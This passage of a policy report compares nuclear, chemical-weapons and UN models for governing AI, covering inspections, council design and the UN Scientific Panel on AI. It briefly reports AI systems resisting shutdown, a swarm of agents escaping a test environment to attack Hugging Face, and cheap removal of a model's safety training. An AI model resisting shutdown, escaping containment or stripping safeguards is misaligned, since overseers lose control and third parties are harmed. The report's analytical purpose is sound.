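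The agency would develop in five phases. National AI safety institutes would first test new models, then share data and methods. Governments would turn the results into common standards at international summits. Monitoring would begin with simple checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised, and move on to remote checks of chips that do not reveal what the chips are computing. On-site inspection of data centres would come last. Belfield takes this gradual approach from the IAEA, which agreed its model for comprehensive inspections only in the early 1970s. He also adopts the IAEA's dual role, so states would receive training and computing infrastructure as well as inspectors.

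He answers the objection that states disagree about the danger of AI by arguing that testing will produce the evidence they need to agree. This is only partly convincing, because governments can agree on a test result and still disagree about how much risk to accept, especially if their own companies would have to slow down. He also rejects the objection that the IAEA has failed, saying that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards and detecting violations.

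None of the five phases covers the choice of a governing board, which the IAEA's drafters found difficult. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than one that includes China, because of general hostility between the two powers, Chinese anger at export controls and Western fears of espionage. This would be a large departure from the IAEA, since the Soviet Union helped write that agency's statute and sat on its board from the start. Under Belfield's plan, the same group of states could build the most advanced models, control the chips and run the inspectorate. He acknowledges that the chip agreement might seem as unfair as the nuclear treaty, and names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as buyers that might resent it, but says it would at least offer excluded states a way to regain access, which existing export controls do not.

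### What the nuclear comparison can show

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of the analyses that discuss an "IAEA for AI" also stress the model's limits. They cite the agency's difficulties with enforcement, the speed of AI development, the leading role of private companies, and the lack of a shared shock comparable to Hiroshima. Many recommend combining features of several institutions instead of copying one.

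Hatz nevertheless finds three uses for the comparison that do not require the technologies to be alike. It supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry and deterrence, helps identify arrangements that are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This defence is sensible, but her choice of sources favours it. She selected works that already used nuclear history to advise on AI and left out those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, so writers who thought the comparison worthless were less likely to appear in her sample.

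One of the works she reviews argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from preventing other states from getting nuclear weapons. If that is right, a common interest between the United States and China matters more to an AI agency than a good statute.

### Copied models and states without computing power

A state that wants a nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and to hide. AI models spread far more easily. Hatz notes that releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, has no close nuclear parallel. By 2025 the website Hugging Face offered more than two million public models, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, and many people run smaller ones on their own computers. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety training with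 ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

Belfield proposes controlling training, before there is a model to copy, and requiring better protection against theft. When he wrote, no company met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. He concedes that his plans would matter much less if developers could build frontier models with far less computing power or spread training across many sites.

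*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes building the checks into chips, which would record large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved installations and report to an authority at intervals. A chip that missed a report would lose some of its functions. These checks could cover models after training, but older chips and smuggled chips would remain outside the system for years. American prosecutors have broken up one smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of chips in eight months. Inspection therefore looks feasible for the largest training runs and for models that stay with their developers, but much less feasible for models already in circulation.

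Another objection is that a board seat would not give states that only use AI the means to build or examine it. Only 30 countries host public cloud centres with the chips needed for advanced AI, and the United States and China have almost as many of these centres as all other countries combined. The former staff member writing in Envoy met senior IAEA officials from poorer countries who made policy on techniques for which their own countries had few specialists, and fears the same will happen with AI. This is one person's recollection, without figures, but holding a post is different from being able to judge an inspector's report.

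Belfield's agency would respond by providing training and computing infrastructure. *The Open-Weight Paradox* goes further and suggests that bodies such as the African Union, the Southeast Asian association ASEAN and the South American bloc Mercosur should carry out the checks themselves, with small states pooling their experts. Development banks or special funds could pay for the first trials. Regional inspectors would gain experience that a board seat alone cannot provide, but they would still depend on chips that essentially only Nvidia designs and only TSMC manufactures.

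## The chemical weapons inspectorate: inspecting private firms

Inspectors of frontier AI would do much of their work at private companies. The closest precedent is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose inspectors routinely enter commercial plants. The OPCW carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. It has 193 member states (FDD, 2021).

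About forty countries negotiated the treaty in Geneva from the early 1970s until September 1992. It opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, explains why the treaty had to cover private firms. Nearly all the ingredients of chemical weapons also have civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in ballpoint ink, and a single chemical step turns it into mustard agent. Satellites cannot detect that step, and the United States alone had about 20,000 chemical plants.

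### How companies helped write the rules

Part of the American chemical industry once lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. Public anger over the use of napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam later persuaded the large companies that military work could ruin their reputations.

In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 per cent of American chemical manufacturing capacity, began to support a ban on chemical weapons. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the companies supported it because they no longer made the weapons and had no sales to lose, because they preferred shaping the treaty to having one imposed on them, and because opposing it would have looked terrible.

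According to *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2012), the Pugwash movement of scientists had already brought diplomats and companies together by organising visits to chemical plants in West Germany, Sweden and the United States in the late 1970s, and in other countries during the 1980s. In September 1989 about 400 delegates from more than 60 countries met in Canberra, including industry representatives who spoke for roughly 95 per cent of the industry's world capacity. An industry forum then met regularly with the negotiators in Geneva.

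In June 1991 the companies asked for more plants to be inspected. The draft treaty concentrated on plants that made certain listed chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. They proposed random inspections of any plant capable of making weapons agents or their ingredients. This would have made cheating harder and spread the burden to the Western firms' competitors. The negotiators widened the inspections, though less than the companies wanted. The US government had turned against the idea because it would have exposed sensitive military sites, and some developing countries wanted to protect their young chemical industries.

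Governments and companies also tried out the rules before the treaty took effect. The records of the Conference on Disarmament, the forum for the Geneva talks, list an Australian paper from February 1992 on a trial inspection of a plant in one of the lower-risk categories. The American association ran seven full trial inspections, according to FAS's *Industry, business support CWC*, a White House fact sheet from 1997. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) records the association's president, Fred Webber, telling senators that it had also tested the declaration forms and found them manageable. Both the White House and Webber were campaigning for ratification at the time, so their praise for the results is somewhat weaker evidence.

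### What the companies gained and conceded

The association's main demand was protection for trade secrets. It obtained rules that limit how much inspectors see and how long they stay, depending on how dangerous a plant's chemicals are.

| Chemicals at the plant | Example | Notice of a routine inspection | Longest visit | Most visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents, little or no commercial use | Sarin | 24 hours | Set for each plant | Set for each plant |
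| Schedule 2: some commercial use | Thiodiglycol | 48 hours | 96 hours | 2 |
| Schedule 3: wide commercial use | Phosphorus trichloride | 120 hours | 24 hours | 2 |
| Other organic chemicals | Acetone | 120 hours | 24 hours | 2 |

Plants below certain quantities are exempt from reporting and inspection. For example, a maker of a Schedule 3 chemical has to report above 30 tonnes a year and can expect inspectors only above 200 tonnes. Companies can negotiate a facility agreement, which settles in advance where inspectors may go and what they may examine.

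In return, companies have to declare each year what they produce and, for the more dangerous chemicals, what they plan to produce. Inspectors, who may come from a competitor's country, can read production records and take samples. The industry also wanted compensation for secrets lost through an inspector's misconduct, but the Office of Technology Assessment noted that the US government would have to accept that liability voluntarily.

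The first American inspections, in 2000, went better than many companies had feared. Brock (2000), in *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*, reported to Congress on the first seven firms. All believed they had protected their secrets while satisfying the inspectors, though a firm could not necessarily tell whether an inspector had learned something useful. One had covered the labels on its pipes, and another had made sure its control-room computers showed nothing sensitive. American officials escorted the inspectors throughout, and an FBI officer was there to guard against spying. The firms put their costs at between $6,000 and $107,000, but they counted different things and nobody audited the figures.

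The companies that shaped the rules were not typical of those that had to follow them. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, pointed out that the association had 191 members, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, had argued that large companies cope well with regulation and that this keeps smaller ones out of the market. The treaty's supporters answered that most of the firms covered would only have to fill in a short form once a year. That addresses the paperwork, but a small firm may still have more to lose than a large one if inspectors see its only valuable process.

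Companies also had a commercial reason to want their governments to join the treaty, which restricts trade in listed chemicals with states outside it. The American industry association estimated that $500–600 million of trade a year would be at risk if the Senate refused to ratify. Since then the industry has tried to keep the OPCW's work narrow. The international association, ICCA, has complained that some of the secretariat's work on chemical safety could imply that the industry is fundamentally unsafe and that the OPCW must fix it.

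### Forty-one seats and a place for industry

All member states meet each year in a conference, where each has one vote. Between meetings, an Executive Council of 41 states supervises the staff. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention divides the council's seats by region and sets how many in each region should, "as a rule", go to the states with the most significant chemical industries.

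| Region | Seats | Of these, for states with large chemical industries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and other states | 10 | 5 |
| Asia or Latin America, in turn | 1 | none |
| Total | 41 | 16 |

Council members serve for two years and have one vote each. Substantive decisions need two-thirds of the whole council, or 28 votes. States pay according to the UN's scale of contributions, and a state that falls two years behind can lose its vote.

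The industry seats resemble the seats for technically advanced states on the nuclear agency's board, but they are less secure. Each regional group picks its own candidates using published data on the size of national industries, and may also consider other regional factors. A country whose industry grows can therefore gain a seat without an amendment to the treaty, though the companies themselves have no seats.

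The rule has not kept Russia on the council, although Russia almost certainly has the largest chemical industry in the Eastern European group. It lost its seat in 2023, when it received 65 of the 66 votes it needed, and has failed to regain it every year since. In November 2026 Poland received 117 votes, Estonia 111 and Russia 46, according to *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS.

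According to TASS's *EU, NATO members interfering in OPCW Executive Council elections*, Russia's deputy envoy complained that EU and NATO members were interfering in a regional group's choice. He warned that any member could now demand a vote against a candidate it disliked. Ukraine's foreign minister replied that a state that breaks the treaty cannot oversee it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat*. Both arguments have some merit, because the elections keep an accused state from judging its own case but also leave the council without a major chemical producer whose plants the OPCW inspects.

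The regional shares of seats are also contested. In November 2026 the Asian group was seeking more, according to TASS's *Russia calls on OPCW member states to support its candidacy*.

### The challenge inspection

Routine visits cover only plants that states have declared. The treaty also lets any member request a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control, declared or not.

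Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out a fast procedure for inspections that one state requests of another. The requesting state sends its request, with the information behind its suspicion, to the council and the director-general at the same time. The director-general checks that the request is complete and begins preparations. The accused state learns of the inspection at least 12 hours before the team reaches its border. It must let the team in, though it may shield equipment and information unrelated to chemical weapons.

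The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all the council's members vote to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. That takes 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. So if the ten members from the Western group and one other abstained, the council could not stop an inspection. Under the plan that Baruch opposed in 1946, by contrast, one great power could have stopped an inspection alone.

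No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States have instead requested other kinds of mission, including in Syria, Ukraine and Britain. The update adds that the negotiators designed challenge inspections for a different political environment. In an October 2025 statement, the director-general reminded the council that the secretariat may not start an investigation on its own initiative (OPCW, 2025).

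The rules suggest further reasons for the lack of requests. A state that asks for an inspection has to reveal some of what it knows, perhaps including how it found out. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim they have cleared it, and the council may consider charging the accuser for an abusive request. The accused state might also retaliate with a request of its own. These reasons are inferences, since governments seldom explain why they decided against a request. It is also hard to know how many violations the possibility of an inspection has prevented.

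Inspectors would also face practical obstacles. By May 2025, 51 member states had not named the points of entry that teams should use, and 107 had supplied no information on radio frequencies. Staff normally serve for at most seven years, which makes experienced inspectors hard to keep. In 2024 the conference allowed the director-general to rehire some who had left.

### The dismissal of José Bustani

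The treaty forbids the OPCW's staff to take instructions from any government and forbids governments to influence them. That protection was tested under the first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani. Member states had reappointed him without opposition in 2000 for a second term, due to end in 2005.

In early 2002 the United States, which paid over a fifth of the OPCW's budget, demanded that Bustani step down. It accused him of mismanaging money, demoralising the staff and starting ill-considered initiatives. Bustani said that Washington objected to his independence, and above all to his efforts to bring Iraq into the treaty. If Iraq had joined, OPCW inspectors would have gone there while the US government was making its case for war.

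In March, the council voted on an American motion of no confidence in Bustani. It received 17 votes to 5, with 18 abstentions, short of the 28 it needed. The United States then called for a special session of the conference, where dismissal required two-thirds of the states present and voting, not counting abstentions. On 22 April the conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, so fewer than half of the states that took part supported the dismissal. Brazil, Russia and China were among those that voted against it.

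In 2003 the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff disputes for many international bodies, ruled the dismissal unlawful. It held that letting governments remove the head of an organisation at will would undermine the independence of international officials. The tribunal awarded Bustani compensation, but he did not return to the post, which another director-general had already taken over. The ruling did not establish why the United States wanted him removed. The timing makes his account of the motive plausible, though the complaints about his management could also have been sincere.

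### The vote of 2018 on naming the users of chemical weapons

For most of its history the OPCW could report that someone had used a chemical weapon but could not say who. From 2016 a joint investigation with the United Nations, mandated by the Security Council, did name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, but it ended in 2017 after Russia vetoed its renewal. In April 2018 a gas cylinder dropped from a helicopter on the Syrian town of Douma killed about 43 people (Greengarden 2020, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*).

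Britain, where a nerve agent had poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter a month earlier, led a group of states that called a special session of the conference. They argued that a ban means little if attackers can stay anonymous. Russia, Syria and Iran opposed the plan. Russia mainly argued that the treaty gave the secretariat no such power, that only an amendment could add it, and that judging states was the Security Council's job. On 27 June 2018 the conference approved the plan by 82 votes to 24.

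The decision required the secretariat to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria, and allowed it to help any other member that asks for assistance in investigating an attack on its own territory. In 2020 the new investigation team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2017. The conference suspended Syria's right to vote and to hold office in April 2021, though Syria remained a member bound by all its obligations, according to the human rights group SNHR. The council restored the right to vote in July 2026, after a new Syrian government cooperated with the inspectors (Hiru News' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026)).

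The same argument now extends to Ukraine. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain called for the OPCW to identify independently who is using chemicals on the battlefield there, and accused Russia of using them.

In 2002 and again in 2018, a determined group of states obtained from the OPCW's full conference what a smaller body had refused or could not deliver. In 2002, the United States used the conference to remove a director-general whom the Executive Council had declined to condemn. In 2018, the conference enabled the OPCW to act despite Russia's veto in the Security Council. A statute for an AI monitoring body would need to treat these cases differently. For instance, it could allow a two-thirds vote to widen an investigation but require stated grounds and an independent hearing before anyone dismisses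 the head of the staff.

### What would carry over to AI developers

Much of the OPCW's inspection procedure would transfer easily to AI. AI companies could help draft declaration forms and host trial inspections while governments were still negotiating. Facility agreements could specify which rooms, screens and records inspectors may see, and inspectors could promise to keep secrets after they leave the job, as OPCW staff do for five years. Inspections could go ahead unless a large majority voted to stop them, a rule that would work as well for data centres as for factories.

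The right to refuse individual inspectors would be more awkward for an AI monitoring body. The United States has barred Cuban and Iranian nationals from inspecting its chemical plants, and the OPCW can send others because its inspectors come from about 60 countries. If the United States and China refused each other's nationals at their AI companies, the monitoring body would have to draw on the much smaller number of frontier model experts from other countries.

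The council formula would transfer less well to AI. Several regions have substantial chemical industries, so reserved seats bring in states whose companies the OPCW inspects. Frontier AI development is so concentrated that in most regions a reserved seat would go to a country without a frontier developer.

Of the inspectorate's methods, its measurements depend most on physical substances. A chemical inspector can take a sample and find traces of a banned agent. The tonnage thresholds are reasonable because a small quantity of most industrial chemicals has little military use. But a single copy of an AI model is as capable as a thousand copies. A firm could also easily move a model to another computer within the five days' notice, which may be too short to remove every trace of a chemical from a plant. The nearest substitute for tonnage is the computing power used in training, which is only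 a rough guide to a model's capability.

The treaty partly addresses new dangers because, besides listing chemicals, it bans any toxic chemical that has no legitimate purpose in the quantity produced, including agents not yet invented. An AI agreement could likewise prohibit certain purposes, but inspectors would find it hard to apply such a rule to a general-purpose model, which serves both legitimate and harmful purposes.

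AI companies also have different motives from chemical manufacturers. The manufacturers supported a ban on a product they had stopped selling, and could hide most of their trade secrets without hiding any evidence of weapons. An AI company's most valuable secrets are its model and training methods, which are largely what an inspector would need to examine. If the inspector could also delay or stop the model, the company would risk its main source of income. AI companies may well help write inspection rules, but they will probably resist more than the chemical industry did, and governments may need an incentive as strong as the chemical treaty's trade restrictions.

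## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

Most countries had no part in the early international agreements on AI. In September 2024 a United Nations advisory body counted the countries that had joined each of seven AI initiatives from outside the UN. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none. The 118 included 48 of Africa's 54 states, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one of the 23 in Eastern Europe and none of the 29 in the Western group.

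The sample somewhat exaggerates the exclusion. One of the seven initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so no country outside the G7 could have joined them all. Two others came from the G20 and the OECD, which also restrict their membership. The advisory body left out regional agreements, two General Assembly resolutions on AI and a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics. Still, it's striking that so many countries had joined none of the seven initiatives, since these also included declarations from the first AI safety summits.

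The advisory body recommended an independent scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue for all member states. Governments accepted both ideas in the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024. They still had to agree on the panel's size and subject matter, and on who would choose its members.

### Negotiating the resolution

The UN ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica led the talks, which opened on 17 January 2025 (Spain's Foreign Ministry, *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations*, 2025). They circulated the first full text, the zero draft, on 19 March. The international business federation ICC (2025) commented on it paragraph by paragraph. The civil-society project CADE summarised the next version in *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The later drafts are available as the United Nations' *Terms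 of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025).

| Text (2025) | Size and choice of members | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; the General Assembly elects 40 advisers | Regions share the advisers' seats equally; candidates must disclose their interests |
| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20 appoints 40 members | A new Plenary on AI elects half the committee and comments on the panel's work |
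| Second revision, 4 June | The Secretary-General proposes a "closed list" of 40; the Assembly appoints them | No Plenary on AI; disclosure is only encouraged |
| Third revision, 24 June | As before, without the word "closed" | Disclosure is compulsory; at most two members of one nationality; no UN staff |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | As before | At most two members of one affiliation, with no limit by nationality |
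| Resolution, 26 August | As before | At most two members of one nationality or affiliation |

The first revision would have given governments the most control. The Plenary on AI would have met twice a year as a subsidiary of the General Assembly, and states would have nominated and elected half of the appointment committee. Three weeks later, both bodies were gone from the text. Instead, the Secretary-General would propose 40 names for 40 places, so the Assembly could do little except accept or reject his list. The fourth revision also dropped the duty to consider candidates nominated by states, but the final text restored it.

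The equal division among regions was also dropped, along with the advisory committee it applied to. The resolution instead calls for "balanced geographic representation" without setting numbers. The published drafts do not identify the states behind these changes.

The panel's subject matter narrowed as well. The zero draft mentioned AI's opportunities, risks, capabilities and impacts, but later versions omitted capabilities. ICC wanted the text to make clear that the panel would do no new research, and the resolution confines it to "synthesizing and analysing existing research". ICC also wanted the experts to include scientists from companies, because much AI expertise is in the private sector. The resolution neither reserves places for them nor excludes them. It excludes military AI from the work of both the panel and the UN's policy dialogue, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

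States were least settled on what the Dialogue should produce. The first revision proposed a declaration that the General Assembly would adopt, the second only a chapter in a later review of the Compact, the third a resolution, and the fourth a negotiated declaration. States eventually agreed that the chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, would consult governments on "common understandings". The advisory body had wanted states to voluntarily report serious AI incidents to one another at the Dialogue, but the resolution's list of topics does not mention incidents.

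On 17 July the two ambassadors, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), put what they called the final draft under a silence procedure, meaning it would pass unless a government objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. At least one government probably objected, because *AI governance cooperation* (2025) lists a fifth revision, dated 1 August, and the adopted text differs from the fourth.

The General Assembly adopted its AI resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August. The United States let it pass, although it was evidently willing to oppose a resolution alone. At the same meeting, it cast the only vote against a resolution on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

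### The forty members

The call for candidates ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 unpaid places, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed the applications. Secretary-General António Guterres announced his choices on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

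The table counts the members by nationality and by the posts listed in the United Nations' *Panel Members*. It places Türkiye and Israel in the Western group. The last column covers members with a current role at a technology company or a bank, including those who also teach.

| UN region | States in the region | Members | Women | Members with a company role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 8 | 5 | 2 (Microsoft, CoastGIS) |
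| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 10 | 3 | 1 (Ghamut) |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 | 1 | 1 (Sberbank) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15 | 7 | 4 (Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce, Multiverse Computing) |
| Total | 193 | 40 | 19 | 8 |

The Western group has about one panel member for every two states, Africa one for every seven, and Latin America and Eastern Europe one for every eight. If the 40 seats had been divided equally, each region would have eight seats. The panel is nevertheless far more diverse than the seven initiatives the advisory body counted. Most members work at universities, and others come from research institutes, a health charity and a news organisation.

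Many of the panel's members work outside their home countries. Two are American, but eight hold posts at American universities, including the members from Iran, Latvia, Senegal and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Half of the African members have posts at universities in Europe or North America. Princeton and ETH Zürich each have two people on the panel, the most the resolution allows from one institution.

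The American AI developers Microsoft, Google and Meta each have an employee on the panel. No member's biography mentions a current post at OpenAI or Anthropic. Some members have less direct ties to industry. Jian Wang of China founded Alibaba's cloud business and now directs a research laboratory, and the South African and Polish members have co-founded companies.

Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they apply and throughout their term. But the resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures, and the official list of members does not include them. An outsider therefore can't check whether, for example, a professor also consults for an AI company. The resolution does require donations to the panel to be public.

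### The American vote against the panel

The General Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026, seventeen months after the Compact. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and the list passed 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. About 70 states did not vote. The UN's account of the meeting contains no explanation from Paraguay.

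Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, because of his ties to Russian institutions. He is a managing director at Sberbank, a leading state-owned bank, and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Mexico regretted that the vote covered the whole list, which left governments no way to vote against a single candidate.

The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and was concerned about how the UN had chosen the panel's members, Inquirer Plus reported.

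The complaint about the selection has some merit. The UN published its criteria and held an open call, but its staff narrowed 2,600 applicants to 40 and the Assembly saw only one list. The membership offers less support for the fear of authoritarian influence. China and the United States have two members each, Russia has one, and no member has a veto. The members elected as co-chairs the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

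The panel can't regulate anything, so the American charge of overreach is probably about what might come later. International bodies do acquire new tasks, as the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates both did, and the panel could supply the evidence for an AI treaty. But states would have to negotiate that treaty separately, and the United States could refuse to join.

The panel started work three weeks after the vote. The United States could not have blocked it, since no state has a veto in the General Assembly. US opposition would matter much more for a body that needed access to American companies.

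### A stronger role for governments

While the talks were under way, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed dividing the panel's work among three levels to combine scientific independence with political support.

- A council of 40 states, elected for three years, would approve the experts and the annual report. Each region would have a few guaranteed seats, and by custom the leading AI countries would always belong.
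- A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the report. People who worked for a government or a company, or earned significant consulting fees from one, could not join it, but former employees could.
- Four working groups of 15 to 20 specialists would supply the material, on capabilities and risks, economic and social impacts, access to AI, and development goals. At most three people in each group could have ties to industry.

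The council would aim for consensus on the report but could approve it with a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40 states. The same majority could change the experts' wording, and any state could add a dissenting footnote. Morse and colleagues chose this rule because the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, relies on consensus and works more slowly. They accepted some political interference so that governments would pay more attention to the findings.

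The actual panel gives governments less influence over what it publishes. The Assembly appoints the members and can question the co-chairs, but the UN does not review or approve the findings. This makes it harder for states to suppress conclusions they dislike. But because no government has endorsed the findings, governments can easily ignore them.

The panel is less independent of industry than the proposal called for. Eight of its 40 members, or 20 per cent, have a company role. Morse and colleagues would have allowed up to three people from industry in a working group, or 15 to 20 per cent of its members. But the working groups would only have supplied material to a committee with no industry employees, whereas the panel's members are jointly responsible for its report.

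Morse and colleagues wanted industry input because they considered companies' information about AI capabilities and risks unequalled. They proposed an industry advisory council, where large and small developers would meet the experts at least three times a year, and a separate council for civil society. The resolution does not provide for regular meetings like these, but it lets the panel consult outside experts informally. What the panel learns from companies therefore depends largely on its members' contacts and on what the companies choose to share.

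This design probably would not have satisfied the United States. Washington objected to the UN's role, and a council seat with a right to add footnotes would have addressed only objections to particular findings. It might well have disliked the council even more than it dislikes the present panel, because 27 other governments could have rewritten the experts' conclusions.

### Expertise and money

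A seat on the panel does not give the member's country computing power, laboratories or officials who can judge a technical report. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, acknowledged part of this when the panel's first report came out. He said AI would not close divides by itself, because its benefits go to places that already have "institutions, skills and data" (United Nations).

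The UN says every government receives the same assessment at the same time, which helps states without AI specialists take part in the Dialogue. This benefits small foreign ministries, which might otherwise depend on briefings from companies or larger states, but it does not help them test models or build data centres. The advisory body had proposed a training network and a global fund for AI as well as the panel, but the resolution created neither the network nor the fund. It only encourages UN agencies to consider the panel's findings in their own training and assistance. At the February vote, China urged the panel to make such support a "core issue".

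The panel's other weakness is funding, because the resolution gives it no budget of its own. The UN's digital office coordinates the secretariat "within existing resources", with staff from the telecommunication union and UNESCO. States, companies and foundations may contribute voluntarily, including by paying for people from developing countries to travel. An AI company could therefore help fund the body that assesses its products. The drafters responded to this risk in the third revision by requiring contributions to be made public.

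The panel can operate with hardly any budget because reviewing published research needs no inspectors or laboratories, and the advisory body had recommended unpaid experts. A small budget also gives an unhappy donor less to withhold. But unpaid work is easier for people whose employers let them do it on paid time, which large companies and wealthy universities are better able to offer. The present arrangement would not be enough if the UN later wanted the panel to run its own tests of frontier models.

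The panel's future is also uncertain. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Compact in 2027, although the current members' terms run until February 2029. In June 2025, the digital-rights group Global Partners Digital raised doubts in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* about whether the new bodies would be transparent and effective.

### What the panel and the Dialogue have produced

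The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report* (2026), a few days before the first full session of the Dialogue, planned for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. The report documents scientific disagreement as well as consensus, and the panel will update it during the year. It also assesses AI's capabilities, although negotiators had removed the word "capabilities" from the panel's mandate.

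The experts warned that AI was advancing faster than scientists could understand it or governments could respond, according to Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026). They found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, would follow instructions. Rudaw reported that some AI systems had resisted attempts to shut them down.

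Later in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The panel described the attack in a thematic brief in September. The UN calls the panel an early-warning system, and the panel had given a general warning before the attack. But the report did not predict this attack, and no company or government had a duty to act on it.

The panel has no right to enter a company, demand records or examine an unreleased model. If a developer conceals a dangerous result, the panel will learn of it only from a leak, a government or an outside researcher. It cannot set standards or recommend a particular policy, and it has no role in military AI.

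The Dialogue has produced even fewer decisions. The UN launched it in September 2025 and put El Salvador and Estonia in charge of the first full session. It meets once a year, half as often as the advisory body wanted, for at most two days, and each meeting ends with a summary by the co-chairs. The "common understandings" due from the second Dialogue will feed into the 2027 review but will not bind anyone. The Dialogue's main achievement so far is giving all 193 member states a place in the discussion, including the 118 that had joined none of the earlier initiatives.

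### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

In the General Assembly's annual debate that autumn, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from only five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and growing inequality.

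On 23 September France, then president of the Security Council, convened ministers for the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Unlike the panel, the Council can consider military uses. France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for international security because it makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. Two months later France led the middle powers' declaration on AI safety.

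The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His wording does not rule out talks between governments, and the United States agreed a narrow arrangement with China on AI incidents that same month. But the United States rejects an international institution with authority over AI, and in February its delegate had objected even to a UN body that only advises.

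The Center on International Cooperation describes the Chinese position at the meeting as the opposite of the American one. In February, China had already supported a larger UN role and asked the panel to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that spoke jointly with China, called for "comprehensive international frameworks" in which those countries would have a fair part. China has also promoted its own AI organisation. Its support for international institutions does not show that it would open Chinese laboratories to foreign inspectors, which neither the panel nor the Dialogue asks of any state.

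The Security Council could in principle do much more than the panel, because its decisions can bind every UN member. But the United States and China can each veto them. As long as the United States rejects international authority over AI, the Council can hold briefings on frontier models but is very unlikely to order anyone to inspect or stop one.

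## The network of AI safety institutes and proposals for a US-led body

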